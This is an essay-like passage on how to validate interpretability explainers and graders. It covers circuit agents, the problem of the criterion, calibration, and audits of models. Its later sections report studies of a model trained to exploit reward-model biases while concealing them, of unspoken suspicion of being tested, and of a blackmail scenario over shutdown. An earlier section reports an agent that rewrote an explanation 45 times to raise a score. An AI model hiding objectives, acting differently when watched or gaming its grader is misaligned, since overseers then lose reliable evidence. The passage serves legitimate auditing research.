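
### Rediscovering published findings

For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains circuits, which are sets of components inside a model that together carry out a task. Most of the components in the study are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, GPT-2 small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found heads for this task that detect the repeated name, heads that suppress it, and "name mover" heads that copy the other name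 to the end of the sentence.

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, starts with 20 prompts for a task and a list of the circuit's components. For each component, it proposes three to five hypotheses, runs experiments and revises the hypotheses. It can look up which tokens a head attends to, or find which words an intermediate activation makes more likely. It can also use activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt to see how the model's answer changes. The agent used its tools about 14 times per component. Claude then grouped the components by function.

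The six tests covered the name task in two models, comparing numbers, completing acronyms, naming the colours of objects and tracking which item is in which box. Human researchers had already published explanations of all six circuits. A judge model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions for that circuit, and the agent scored a point if the match was right. The agent did fairly well, but no better than a simpler system that received a fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its explanations in one pass.

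These scores are hard to interpret. The judge had few descriptions to choose from, and only two on the number task, where a random choice would have been right half the time. The published descriptions may also be wrong. One head in Pythia-160M was known as a "previous-token" head, but when Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 ordinary passages, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that lost a point for rejecting that description may therefore have been right.

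The more serious problem is that the models may remember the published findings. When asked about the name circuit, Claude listed its heads by position and described what they do without running any experiments. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. This was hard to tell from the agent's work, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used its own wording and still made mistakes. For the box task, Claude guessed, again without experiments, a procedure much like the published one.

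To find out whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed each experimental result with a shuffled version of itself:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{original result}+\alpha\times\text{shuffled result}.$$

On the name task, accuracy fell sharply once the noise level $\alpha$ passed 0.7. Noise would not have affected an agent that only recited what it remembered, so the experiments did influence this agent's answers. At lower noise levels, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the agent could still see the pattern, or perhaps because it filled the gaps from memory.

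If Nina wants to use such an agent on a circuit that nobody has studied, its success on famous circuits is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent with poor research skills could also have done well on them by remembering published findings.

### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that uses neither published explanations nor a judge. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The researchers make separate swaps of the weights that determine where a head looks (KQ) and the weights that determine what it copies (OV). The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

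$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's next-token predictions change after a swap. It is 0 if they don't change at all.

A good grouping puts heads near others in their own group and far from the rest. If $a$ is a head's average distance from its own group and $b$ its average distance from the nearest other group, its silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. A head with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.5$ scores 0.6, and the score is negative when a head is closer to another group than to its own.

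For the name circuit in GPT-2 small, random groupings averaged −0.28, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and the published grouping scored 0.21. The agent also beat random groupings on the other four circuits with results, but not by enough to suggest that it usually found the right groups. Its best attempt at the acronym circuit scored 0.30, higher than the published grouping's 0.16, which a test of agreement with publications could not have shown.

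Memory helps on this test only if the remembered grouping fits how the subject model behaves. But the silhouette score doesn't depend on the agent's descriptions. It would be the same if the agent kept the groups but called the name movers "punctuation heads". Nina could learn from the score that certain heads belong together, but would still need another reason to believe the agent's descriptions of them.

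### Inheriting a teacher's mistakes

Earlier interpretability results can also serve as training data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train explainers to reproduce the answers of existing methods. If $T(M,q)$ is the answer that a method gives to question $q$ about subject model $M$, the explainer's loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(T(M,q)\mid q)\big].$$

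This is lowest when the explainer gives the teaching method's answer with the highest possible probability, whether or not that answer is true.

How much this matters depends on the teaching method. For two kinds of question, the training answers come from experiments on the subject model. One experiment patches an activation and records whether the model's answer changes, say from "France" to "Italy". The other removes a hint from a multiple-choice question and records whether the answer changes. For the third kind, which asks what a feature responds to, the training answers are Neuronpedia labels written by an automated pipeline.

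The researchers wanted to know whether a model explains itself better than other models do. (Strictly, a fine-tuned copy explains the original.) For features of Llama-3.1-8B, they compared several explainers by simulation score, here multiplied by 100:

| Source of the explanations | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
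| Llama-3.1-70B, with prior training to align its activations | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Neuronpedia's own labels | 43.3 | – |

Llama-3.1-8B did much better than Qwen, and on whole activations it also beat a model nine times its size. Li and colleagues call this advantage "privileged access". But Llama-3-8B, a separate and very similar model, did about as well, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations. A model doesn't have to be explaining itself to benefit.

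In the patching experiments, each model predicted its own results better than the other model did. Qwen predicted its own results exactly 64% of the time, while Llama predicted Qwen's 54% of the time. Llama predicted its own results exactly 49% of the time, while Qwen predicted Llama's 42% of the time. In the hint experiments, however, Qwen predicted 33% of Llama's results exactly and Llama predicted only 18% of its own, so a more capable outsider can sometimes predict a model's results better than the model itself can.

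The feature explainer can inherit errors from Neuronpedia's labels. Random mistakes may largely cancel out in training, but the explainer will learn mistakes that follow a pattern. If Neuronpedia's pipeline usually calls spelling features "short substrings", the explainer will too. One of the tests may reward this mistake, because GPT-4.1-mini graded new labels by their similarity to Neuronpedia's. It would give "short substrings" full marks and "tokens ending in 'u'" a lower mark, even if the second label were correct. People agreed with about 81% of a sample of its grades, but this doesn't show that the labels were correct, since two similar labels can both be wrong.

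The simulation scores are better evidence because they use recorded activations. The trained explainer scored slightly higher than the labels it learned from, so it can't simply have copied all their faults. The researchers also examined 100 cases that the judge had scored zero, and attributed only 27% to real failures of the explainer. Most of the others came from faulty Neuronpedia labels, inconsistent judging or rarely active features.

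However, the simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia labels, so it may share the explainer's wording patterns and do well with labels that would mislead a person.

People could correct the training labels before an explainer learns from them. Llama reached 71% of its final performance with about 1,000 labels per layer, or roughly 32,000 in total. At ten minutes per label, one person could check them all in under three working years.

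### When experts score worse than models

Parkhamchuk and Payne asked experienced interpretability researchers to explain 27 features using prompt tests and by strengthening or weakening a feature to see its effect on the output. They compared these explanations with those from their own agent and from EleutherAI's delphi. Their summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for delphi. But 58% is the experts' detection score, while the other two figures are averages over three methods. The full results are closer:

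| | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding (similarity of meaning between explanation and passage) | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

The experts' explanations scored about the same as the automated ones on embedding but far lower on detection and fuzzing, where guessing would score about 50%. These results could mean that the experts' explanations were worse or that the scorer was bad at applying them. The scorer was the same model that had written the automated explanations.

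For at least one feature, comparing the wording of the two explanations is enough to settle the question. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's explanation scored 59%. It said that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date".

Suppose that active and inactive passages count equally. To score 97.5% with delphi's explanation, the scorer must have accepted at least 95% of the active passages. If it accepted them because they contained "so far", a scorer correctly applying the expert's explanation would accept them too, since that explanation also covers them. Its score could then fall to 59% only if at least 77% of the inactive passages contained one of the expert's three phrases. Ordinary text hardly ever contains them, so the scorer almost certainly misapplied the explanation. Nina could confirm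 this by searching the test passages for the three phrases.

In another case, the expert wrote that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That explanation scored 55%, while delphi's description of the text that activates the feature scored 85.5%. Both explanations could be true, because the expert described what the feature does and detection tests only where it is active. A third expert explanation, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5%, though it seemed accurate when the researchers tested it by hand. A score so far below 50% means that the scorer was wrong more often with the explanation than it would have been by guessing. Either the explanation was badly wrong or the scorer misunderstood it, and someone would have to read the passages to find out which.

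Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' explanations were better because they covered weak activations as well as strong ones, and that the added qualifications confused the scorer. The "so far" example supports this. But Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the quality criteria that the experts wrote to meet, so their preference for the experts' explanations is not independent evidence that those explanations were better.

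They also suggest that the features themselves may limit how well any explanation can score. That could explain why the agent and delphi got similar results, but not why the experts scored 14 points below the agent.

Treating the score as the standard also changed how the agent worked. In one run it reworded an explanation 45 times, seeking a 2% improvement, without investigating the feature any further. It rarely used its tool for measuring a feature's effect on the output, because the results didn't raise its score. As the researchers revised its instructions, its explanations became more like delphi's. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and delphi.

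### The problem of the criterion

To find out whether the experts or the scorer failed, Nina needs to know which explanations are correct. That requires a good test of correctness, which the scorer was supposed to be. This is the problem of the criterion, which comes from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus.

Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, illustrates the problem with a pile of apples. People can sort good apples from bad ones because they already know how each kind looks and tastes. To sort good beliefs from bad ones, they need a method, and the obvious way to choose one is to see which picks out the good beliefs, which requires already knowing which beliefs are good.

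The circle arises from the questions of what we know and how we decide whether we know it. Chisholm describes three responses. A "methodist" starts from a general test and uses it to decide what people know. John Locke, for example, accepted beliefs that came from sense experience in the right way. A "particularist" starts from clear cases and works out a test from them. G. E. Moore, for example, held that he knew he had a hand, and that any theory implying otherwise must be wrong. A sceptic says that we can't answer either question without first answering the other, so we can't answer them at all.

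Chisholm prefers particularism. He objects that methodists start from a sweeping rule without giving any reason for it, and that Locke's kind of test rejects good beliefs along with bad ones. But he admits that particularism also takes its starting point for granted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, he thinks scepticism does too, because it assumes that neither question has an independent answer. Other philosophers prefer reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust their tests and their judgements about cases together until they fit.

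A methodist would conclude from the 58% that the experts did badly, while a particularist would conclude from "so far" and "thus far" that the scorer is faulty. The particularist has a much easier task here than in Chisholm's problem, because Nina can check where a phrase occurs without relying on the explainer or the scorer, whereas Moore could not check that he had a hand without relying on his senses. Her eyesight and memory may still need a philosophical defence, but that is no reason to doubt this check more than any other observation.

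Reflective equilibrium would be risky if it involved only models. An agent that keeps rewriting its explanations until a scorer can use them will end up agreeing with the scorer, whatever the scorer's faults. Nina should also be willing to revise the scorer when a clear case shows it is wrong.

### Does every grader need a grader?

Chisholm notes that choosing a method by means of another method leads to an infinite regress. The same argument applies to graders:

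1. A grader's verdict is a reason to accept an explanation only if someone has already shown that the grader is reliable.
2. Only another grader can show that a grader is reliable.
3. A grader can't show that it is reliable itself, and a circle of graders can't do so either.
4. There are only finitely many graders.
5. So no grader's verdict is ever a reason to accept an explanation.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Alston would reject the first premise for basic sources such as perception, but it is more plausible for a language model that people can test. The second premise is the weak one. Two recent papers formalise the worry, and it matters whether they support this premise.

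In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) study systems in which one language model consults another as a tool. They define a claim's warrant as a chain that links the claim to observations through accepted rules of inference. "Semantic laundering" happens when a poorly supported claim gains status by passing through a trusted interface, without any new observation or valid inference to support it. For example, a system might record a model's guess that a task is risky as a "tool result" and then treat it as a fact.

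Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem assumes that a system treats the outputs of models and tools as the same kind of proposition, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets propositions from language models affect whether it asserts a claim, asserts it conditionally or rejects it. Suppose one model makes claim $p_1$ and a second model, acting as a tool, returns verdict $p_2$. The system accepts $p_2$ as an observation and uses it to decide the status of $p_1$. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is then inevitable, and that using a better second model wouldn't help.

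The assumptions don't support that conclusion. They show that the status of $p_1$ can depend on another proposition of the same kind. Circularity also requires that $p_2$ come from the source whose reliability is in question, or depend on trusting that source. One witness's testimony can support another's without any circularity. The proof reaches its conclusion by adding that both claims come from "the same epistemic process", which none of the three assumptions implies. If the two models share their errors, the second adds little support, but whether they do depends on the models, and researchers can test it.

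The theorem does show that such a system has no protection against laundering, because it would treat a worthless verdict the same as a well-tested one. The paper proposes tracking which tools observe the world, which calculate from observations and which generate claims, and never recording a generated claim as an observation. By this standard, the explain-and-score loop is acceptable as long as people treat the scorer's outputs as predictions to compare with recorded activations. Using Neuronpedia's labels as "gold" answers is clearly laundering. The remedy doesn't require another grader, so the paper doesn't support the second premise of the regress.

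Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, comes closer to supporting it. In this theory, an agent's perception sorts all possible inputs into cells, and the agent can't distinguish inputs in the same cell. If $P_A(s)$ is what agent $A$ perceives when given input $s$, then $s$ and $s'$ are in the same cell when $P_A(s)=P_A(s')$. Anything that $A$ works out from its perception must then be the same for both:

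$$f=g\circ P_A\ \text{ and }\ P_A(s)=P_A(s')\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(s)=f(s').$$

A scorer that can't detect how tokens end will give a token ending in "u" the same score as one that differs only in its ending. Testing the scorer on each token separately won't reveal this limitation, because it has no information about the difference. A good result won't reveal it either, because a pass from a scorer that is too coarse for the task looks the same as a pass from an adequate one.

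Mahran argues that establishing a grader's limits would take a sharper grader, which would have limits of its own, so the regress has no privileged end point. This would follow if the second grader had to be sharper in every respect, but to expose a blind spot, the theory itself requires only something that can tell apart the two inputs the grader confuses. A one-line program can check whether a token ends in "u", though it is useless for nearly everything else, and checking that program doesn't require a more capable one.

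Mahran also proves that a group can draw more distinctions than any of its members. In one example, a judge of worked solutions sees only the final answers, and a second observer sees only whether the reasoning is valid. Together they can distinguish all 20 possible solutions, though neither is sharper than the other. So even in this theory, a grader's blind spots can be found without a better grader.

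The regress also doesn't follow directly from the theory, because the cells describe which differences a grader can detect, not how often its verdicts are right. Mahran acknowledges that being able to draw a distinction is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well. To estimate how often a grader is right, people need a sample of cases with known answers. They can have these without being better graders, because they may have built the cases themselves or measured the answers directly. For example, someone who can't hear the difference between two notes can still test a musician with tuning forks stamped with their pitch.

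The second premise is therefore false for claims about where a feature is active or what happens when someone swaps two heads. It may be true in practice for the claim that a model is hiding a goal, if nobody has cases where the answer is known. A second language model could judge that claim and a third could judge the second, but until someone finds or builds such cases, Nina could not tell whether the third was any better than the first.

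## What counts as an independent check on the explaining model?

Cases with known answers can stop the regress of graders. But an explainer may do well on such cases and still be unreliable where people use it, so it matters which cases they are and how anyone knows the answers. A dipstick is a good test of Roxanne's fuel gauge for three reasons:

1. The gauge could fail. If it reads full and the dipstick comes up half dry, the gauge is wrong.
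2. She can accept the result without trusting the gauge, or anything that tends to be wrong when the gauge is.
3. She can test the gauge in conditions like those in which she will rely on it. A test on level ground would tell her little about its readings on a hill.

A check on an explainer is independent to the extent that it meets the same conditions. A one-line program that looks for tokens ending in "u" shares almost none of an explainer's errors about spelling. A second language model probably shares some of them. A person who reads the excerpts can also make mistakes, and may also notice topics before letters. A check can be independent for one error and not for another, so Nina should ask which errors it could expose.

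### Known signals

Physicists have a similar problem with new instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes several strategies for dealing with it, many of them from the work of Allan Franklin. One is calibration, which tests whether the instrument can reproduce a known result. Hydrogen, for example, gives off light at a well-known set of wavelengths, the Balmer series. If a new spectrometer reproduces these wavelengths, physicists have some reason to trust it on an unfamiliar substance, and if it doesn't, they have reason to doubt it.

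Another strategy uses known contamination. Experimenters who could not prepare a pure sample sometimes put the substance in an oil paste, then checked that the oil's spectrum appeared in the result. A research team could do much the same by mixing a few features it already understands into every batch it gives the explainer.

Ian Hacking gave two more reasons for trusting an instrument. If someone stains a cell and the image changes as expected, that is a reason to trust both the microscope and the observation. And if very different kinds of microscope show the same pattern of dots, the dots are probably real, because the instruments have different systematic errors. Two language models with similar training are more likely to share errors, like two microscopes of the same design, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

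The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that calibration can settle a real dispute, because scientists judge an instrument good by its results and judge the results good because the instrument is. He calls this problem the experimenter's regress, which Perovic (2017) summarises in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*. Collins thinks that only an agreement from outside the experimental procedure ends the circle. Franklin replies that calibration lets physicists validate results independently of how they interpret them.

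Collins's main example is Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves with large metal bars. Other physicists calibrated such bars with electrostatic pulses. Collins argues that Weber could have defended his results for longer by denying that a pulse affects a bar the way a gravitational wave does. He could also have rejected calibration with rotating dumbbells, whose gravity acts on the bar from close by.

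This is a good objection, because no calibration establishes by itself that the test cases resemble the real ones. But the fact that Weber could reject a calibration doesn't mean he had a good reason to, and Collins denies having argued that Weber's critics were irrational. For an explaining model, the objection means a known-answer test is only as good as the reasons for thinking its cases resemble the unknown ones.

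### Thermometers without a standard

Early thermometer makers had no known temperatures to check their instruments against between the freezing and boiling points of water. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of the same name, explains that testing whether mercury expands evenly as it warms requires knowing the true temperature, which requires a thermometer. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all agreed at 0 and 100 degrees, but when the mercury one read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26.

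Jean-André De Luc tried to calculate the correct temperature in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. The mercury thermometer came closest, reading 38.6 where the calculation gave 40. But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, which John Dalton and others disputed.

Henri Victor Regnault avoided such assumptions in the 1840s by testing only whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers disagreed. When the air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other.

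This was a better consistency test than Nina's repeated questions to the explainer, because Regnault varied two likely causes of error, the glass and the density of the air, whereas Nina varied only the excerpts. She could improve her test by changing the topics of the excerpts while keeping the spelling pattern that activates the feature. An explainer that had mistaken the spelling pattern for a topic would then probably change its label.

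Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals. If air expanded unevenly in the same way at every density, all his air thermometers would have agreed on the wrong temperature. He was also fortunate to get a clear result, because the test couldn't have decided between two types of thermometer that each passed but disagreed with each other.

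The test also depends on a thing having only one temperature at a time, but a feature can have two true descriptions. For example, an expert might describe the word a feature predicts, while an explainer describes the text that activates it. Disagreement between labels is therefore weaker evidence of error than disagreement between thermometers.

Regnault had just discredited mercury thermometers, but his air thermometer used them to measure the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate, partly because the tubes held so little air that any error would be small, and partly because Regnault tested the final readings. Similarly, a doubtful language model may be acceptable inside a check if its mistakes could change the result only slightly or would show up in the result.

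### Testing a method by other methods

Fleisher's *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* makes this kind of testing part of a theory of justification. On this theory, a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable method that has passed enough tests against the person's other methods. Two methods pass such a test when, at about the same time, they produce beliefs that match or support each other. The person need not remember the tests or have done them on purpose.

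Roxanne has never tested her gauge, so she isn't justified in believing that the tank is full, and her bootstrapping stops at the first step. Most drivers have some check on their gauges, because they notice how much fuel they put in when the gauge reads half. Crystal-gazing fails when the predicted stranger doesn't appear. Gazers can avoid outright failure by making vague predictions, but whatever happens then gives those predictions little support. A label that says a feature is "related to" food has the same problem.

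The proposal fits ordinary practice well, and it applies even to eyesight and memory, which may be basic sources in Alston's sense. But it doesn't require the other methods to make different errors from the one being tested. If all of Nina's other methods for interpreting features are language models, an explainer could pass every test while sharing their mistakes. Fleisher could reply that such an explainer is unreliable, so her belief would still be unjustified. That is correct, but Nina couldn't know that the explainer was unreliable. It is also unclear what counts as one method, since an explainer that has passed many tests on topics may never have been tested on spelling.

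### Functions that someone wrote

Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) apply Franklin's strategy directly in *FIND*. They wrote more than 2,000 functions that resemble parts of a neural network, so they know what each one does. One function reverses a word, and another returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. The explainer chooses inputs, observes the outputs and describes the function.

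The best agent tested failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. Explainers tended to find the overall pattern but miss local exceptions, much as a slightly too broad label does. Current models are far stronger than those of 2023, so the percentage is now mainly of historical interest, but the test's design is still useful.

For functions on numbers, the explainer writes a program, and the researchers compare its outputs with those of the true function. If $f$ is the true function and $g$ is the explainer's version, the error is

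$$\frac{\mathbb E[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb E[f(x)^2]},$$

averaged over inputs from −128 to 128. A result below 0.1 counts as a success. No language model judges the outcome, so this test depends very little on trusting one.

The check can still miss an exception. Suppose $f(x)=x$ except between 50 and 60, where it returns about 0, and the explainer writes $g(x)=x$. The squared error averages about 3,000 in that interval, which covers only 4% of the range. The overall error is about 0.02, so the incomplete answer passes. The researchers therefore also ask the explainer to give the end points of any such interval.

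Descriptions in ordinary language need a judge, so a language model reads each one and picks which of three input-output pairs fits it. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Given "country to capital", the judge should choose "Germany, Berlin" over "ruby, red", even if the description omits how the function behaves on South American countries. The test could expose that omission only if the correct pair involved a South American country. The result also depends on how the judge interprets the description, even though the researchers know the right answer.

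In some cases a language model also acts as the function to be explained. The researchers instructed Vicuna-13B to rate how closely a word relates to a topic such as plants and botany. They checked its ratings against concepts that people had linked to each topic. The ratings averaged 0.85 for those concepts and 0.08 for concepts from other topics, so the model mostly did what they intended. Where it didn't, an explainer could receive a lower score for describing what the model actually did.

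The larger doubt is whether these functions resemble features in real networks. Each function has a short description because a person started from one, but a real feature may have none. An explainer that always finds a neat rule would do well on FIND and then invent rules for such features, as one did when it interpreted a random network's "Stark" feature as relating to authority. To test for this, a benchmark would need functions where the right answer is that there is no simple pattern.

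### Changing a feature and reading the result

Intervention scoring is interpretability's counterpart to staining a cell. It tests an explanation of what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues use it for features that have no simple description in terms of the text that activates them, such as one they found in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation.

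They first strengthen the feature on 10 prompts and show Llama 3.1 8B the tokens that became more likely. Llama writes a short explanation, such as "reputation". The subject model then continues 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, with and without the intervention. The scorer, another version of Llama 3.1 8B, reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the explanation. If $z$ is the explanation, $i$ a continuation with the intervention and $g$ one without it, the score is

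$$S=\mathbb E\big[\log p(z\mid i)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log p(z\mid g)\big].$$

For example, if the logarithm averages −4 with the intervention and −5 without it, the score is 1. A very strong intervention can make the model produce nearly the same words every time. That output is easy to describe whatever the feature does, so Paulo and colleagues compare interventions of equal strength.

An explanation can fail this check. Scores were lower for an untrained autoencoder with random directions and for explanations shuffled between features. The explainer also can't affect what the subject model writes. But the language model that judges whether the writing fits the explanation is almost the same model as the explainer.

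An error that the explainer and scorer share usually lowers the score in the explain-and-score loop, but it can raise the score in intervention scoring, which uses the scorer's own probabilities. If Llama wrongly associates words about law courts with reputation, it could label a feature for courtroom words "reputation" and also assign that label a higher probability after text about courts. Shuffling the explanations would not reveal this mistake.

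Nina could depend less on Llama by listing words such as "renowned" and "disgraced" before the experiment and having a program count them in both sets of continuations. The count would miss some relevant phrases, but courtroom words wouldn't increase it.

In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes a more practical test: an explanation is good if it helps experts notice errors and if changes based on it fix them. In one example, a patient has a cough after a long flight, and a model diagnoses a lung infection. The explanation is that features for lung infection were very active and the flight had little influence. A doctor can question this using medical knowledge that doesn't come from the explainer, and engineers can test whether changing the features improves later diagnoses.

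Such a repair could fail, so its success would be evidence for the explanation, though stronger evidence for some parts than for others. Weakening the features for lung infection should reduce diagnoses of infection whether or not the model had overlooked the flight.

### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can test explanations of a hidden motive by training a motive into a model and seeing whether an investigator finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly found in all reward models, which grade answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

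An auditing agent then questioned the model and examined its internals. It succeeded only if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models; finding a habit, such as the chocolate, was not enough. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had not learned about the earlier paper that introduced this test, so could not recall the answer. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a verbalizer and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

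The auditors could clearly fail, and the right answer came from the audited model's training rather than from anyone's interpretation of the model. But another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the reports. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. This guaranteed agreement on those 22 reports, so only a fresh sample could show how well the grader does on others. The researchers also changed an earlier version of the instructions to give more credit for evidence from inside the audited model. That seems fair, but it favours auditors with tools that supply such evidence.

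The result is stronger evidence that the verbalizer is useful for auditing than that it reads activations. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had information about the fictitious study and might have mentioned "reward model biases" without finding them in the activation. Where the information came from doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the objective.

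The choice of layer also mattered. The verbalizer succeeded on activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalizers trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. In a real audit, an auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

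With a success rate this low, an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose Nina gives a model a 0.50 probability of having one, and that an audit would detect a real one 15% of the time and never report a false one. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to $0.85/(0.85+1)$, or about 0.46. Ten unsuccessful audits would lower it to about 0.16 if their errors were independent, but ten audits with the same verbalizer at the same layer would tend to miss the same things. To interpret a positive report, she would also need to know how often auditors report hidden objectives in models that have none.

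Collins's objection applies here too. The planted objective came with documents that named and described it, which probably made it easier to put into words. A motive that developed by itself during training might have no name. Anthropic calls the exercise a "toy model" of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously. Researchers could answer part of the objection by planting objectives in several ways, including through rewards alone, and checking whether the success rate falls.

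### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, which makes the test less informative. Claude sometimes states its suspicion. One simulated scenario tests whether Claude will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined without mentioning any suspicion, but the verbalizer's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

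No one planted or can directly observe the model's suspicion that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the verbalizer's descriptions change in situations where the suspicion should change. They took 50 random tokens from each response and had a model grade the verbalizer's description of each one. They counted the whole transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness of being tested. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, which shows that it classified the descriptions much as they did, but not that the descriptions were true.

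The first of three comparisons was between tests and ordinary use. The readings indicated awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test.

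For the second comparison, they recorded the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched prompt, then added that difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model responded. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the rate of awareness and subtracting it lowered the rate. Lastly, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

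The readings could have failed any of these comparisons, and together they make it unlikely that the verbalizer mentions tests at random. The any-of-50 rule makes random mentions worth considering. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of falsely mentioning a test, the rule would flag

$$1-(1-0.006)^{50}\approx 26\%$$

of transcripts. But the same error rate should have flagged about as many ordinary conversations, and it didn't.

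It is harder to rule out that the readings track the idea of testing rather than a belief. A person reading an exam paper in a museum recognises an exam without thinking that they are sitting one. Similarly, the subject model might represent "this looks like a benchmark question" without representing "I am being tested". Both possibilities predict the results of all three comparisons:

| Situation | If the readings track belief | If they track the idea of testing | Result |
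|---|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with ordinary use | Higher | Higher | Higher on most tests |
| Adding the "undergoing testing" difference | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Making test prompts more realistic | Lower | Lower | Lower or unchanged |
| Ordinary conversations about designing tests | Low | High | At least two flagged |

The last row comes from the control data, where the readings flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, as one would expect if the readings track the idea of testing. Two cases are weak evidence, and helping to write a test could plausibly raise a model's estimate that it is being tested. But a larger set of such conversations would distinguish the two explanations better than more comparisons of the other kinds. So would real tests that don't look like tests, provided the model had some other way of detecting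 them.

The verbalizer might also have made the inference itself. It could recover the style of a chemistry benchmark from an activation and conclude that this is a test, even if the subject model did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely than if they had asked the model a follow-up question about the whole transcript, because the verbalizer receives only one activation at a time. They acknowledge elsewhere that a verbalizer could describe things an activation doesn't contain.

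The blackmail test comes closer to having a known signal, because the model often stated its suspicion. The readings indicated awareness less often than the model voiced it. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, but the descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it either. So the verbalizer missed awareness where the independent evidence for it was strongest, and a low reading elsewhere is weak evidence that a model suspects nothing.

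The researchers conclude that the readings rise and fall with the model's suspicion but don't measure its strength. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% chance to being tested. Thermometer makers had the same problem, since a liquid that always expands when heated can show which of two baths is warmer but not by how much. But they could also feel the difference between a warm bath and a cold one, whereas researchers have to assume that a more realistic prompt makes a model less suspicious. The assumption is plausible, and the comparisons support the weaker conclusion that the readings respond to something related to testing, which may or may not be a belief.

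### From checked claims to claims about motives

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their results on false claims cover only claims about the input text. They don't conclude that a verbalizer should be trusted more about what the model intends if it is usually right about what a passage says, though that would be a natural inference.

A verbalizer that describes a text correctly may still be wrong about the model's motives, because describing the text may depend on abilities that don't help with motives. The verbalizer can recover the passage's words from the activation and summarise them, but that summary would not contain the model's intentions. Developers can also check claims about the text against the text itself, and adjust their methods until fewer are wrong. Mistaken claims about motives are much harder to notice, so they are more likely to survive this process.

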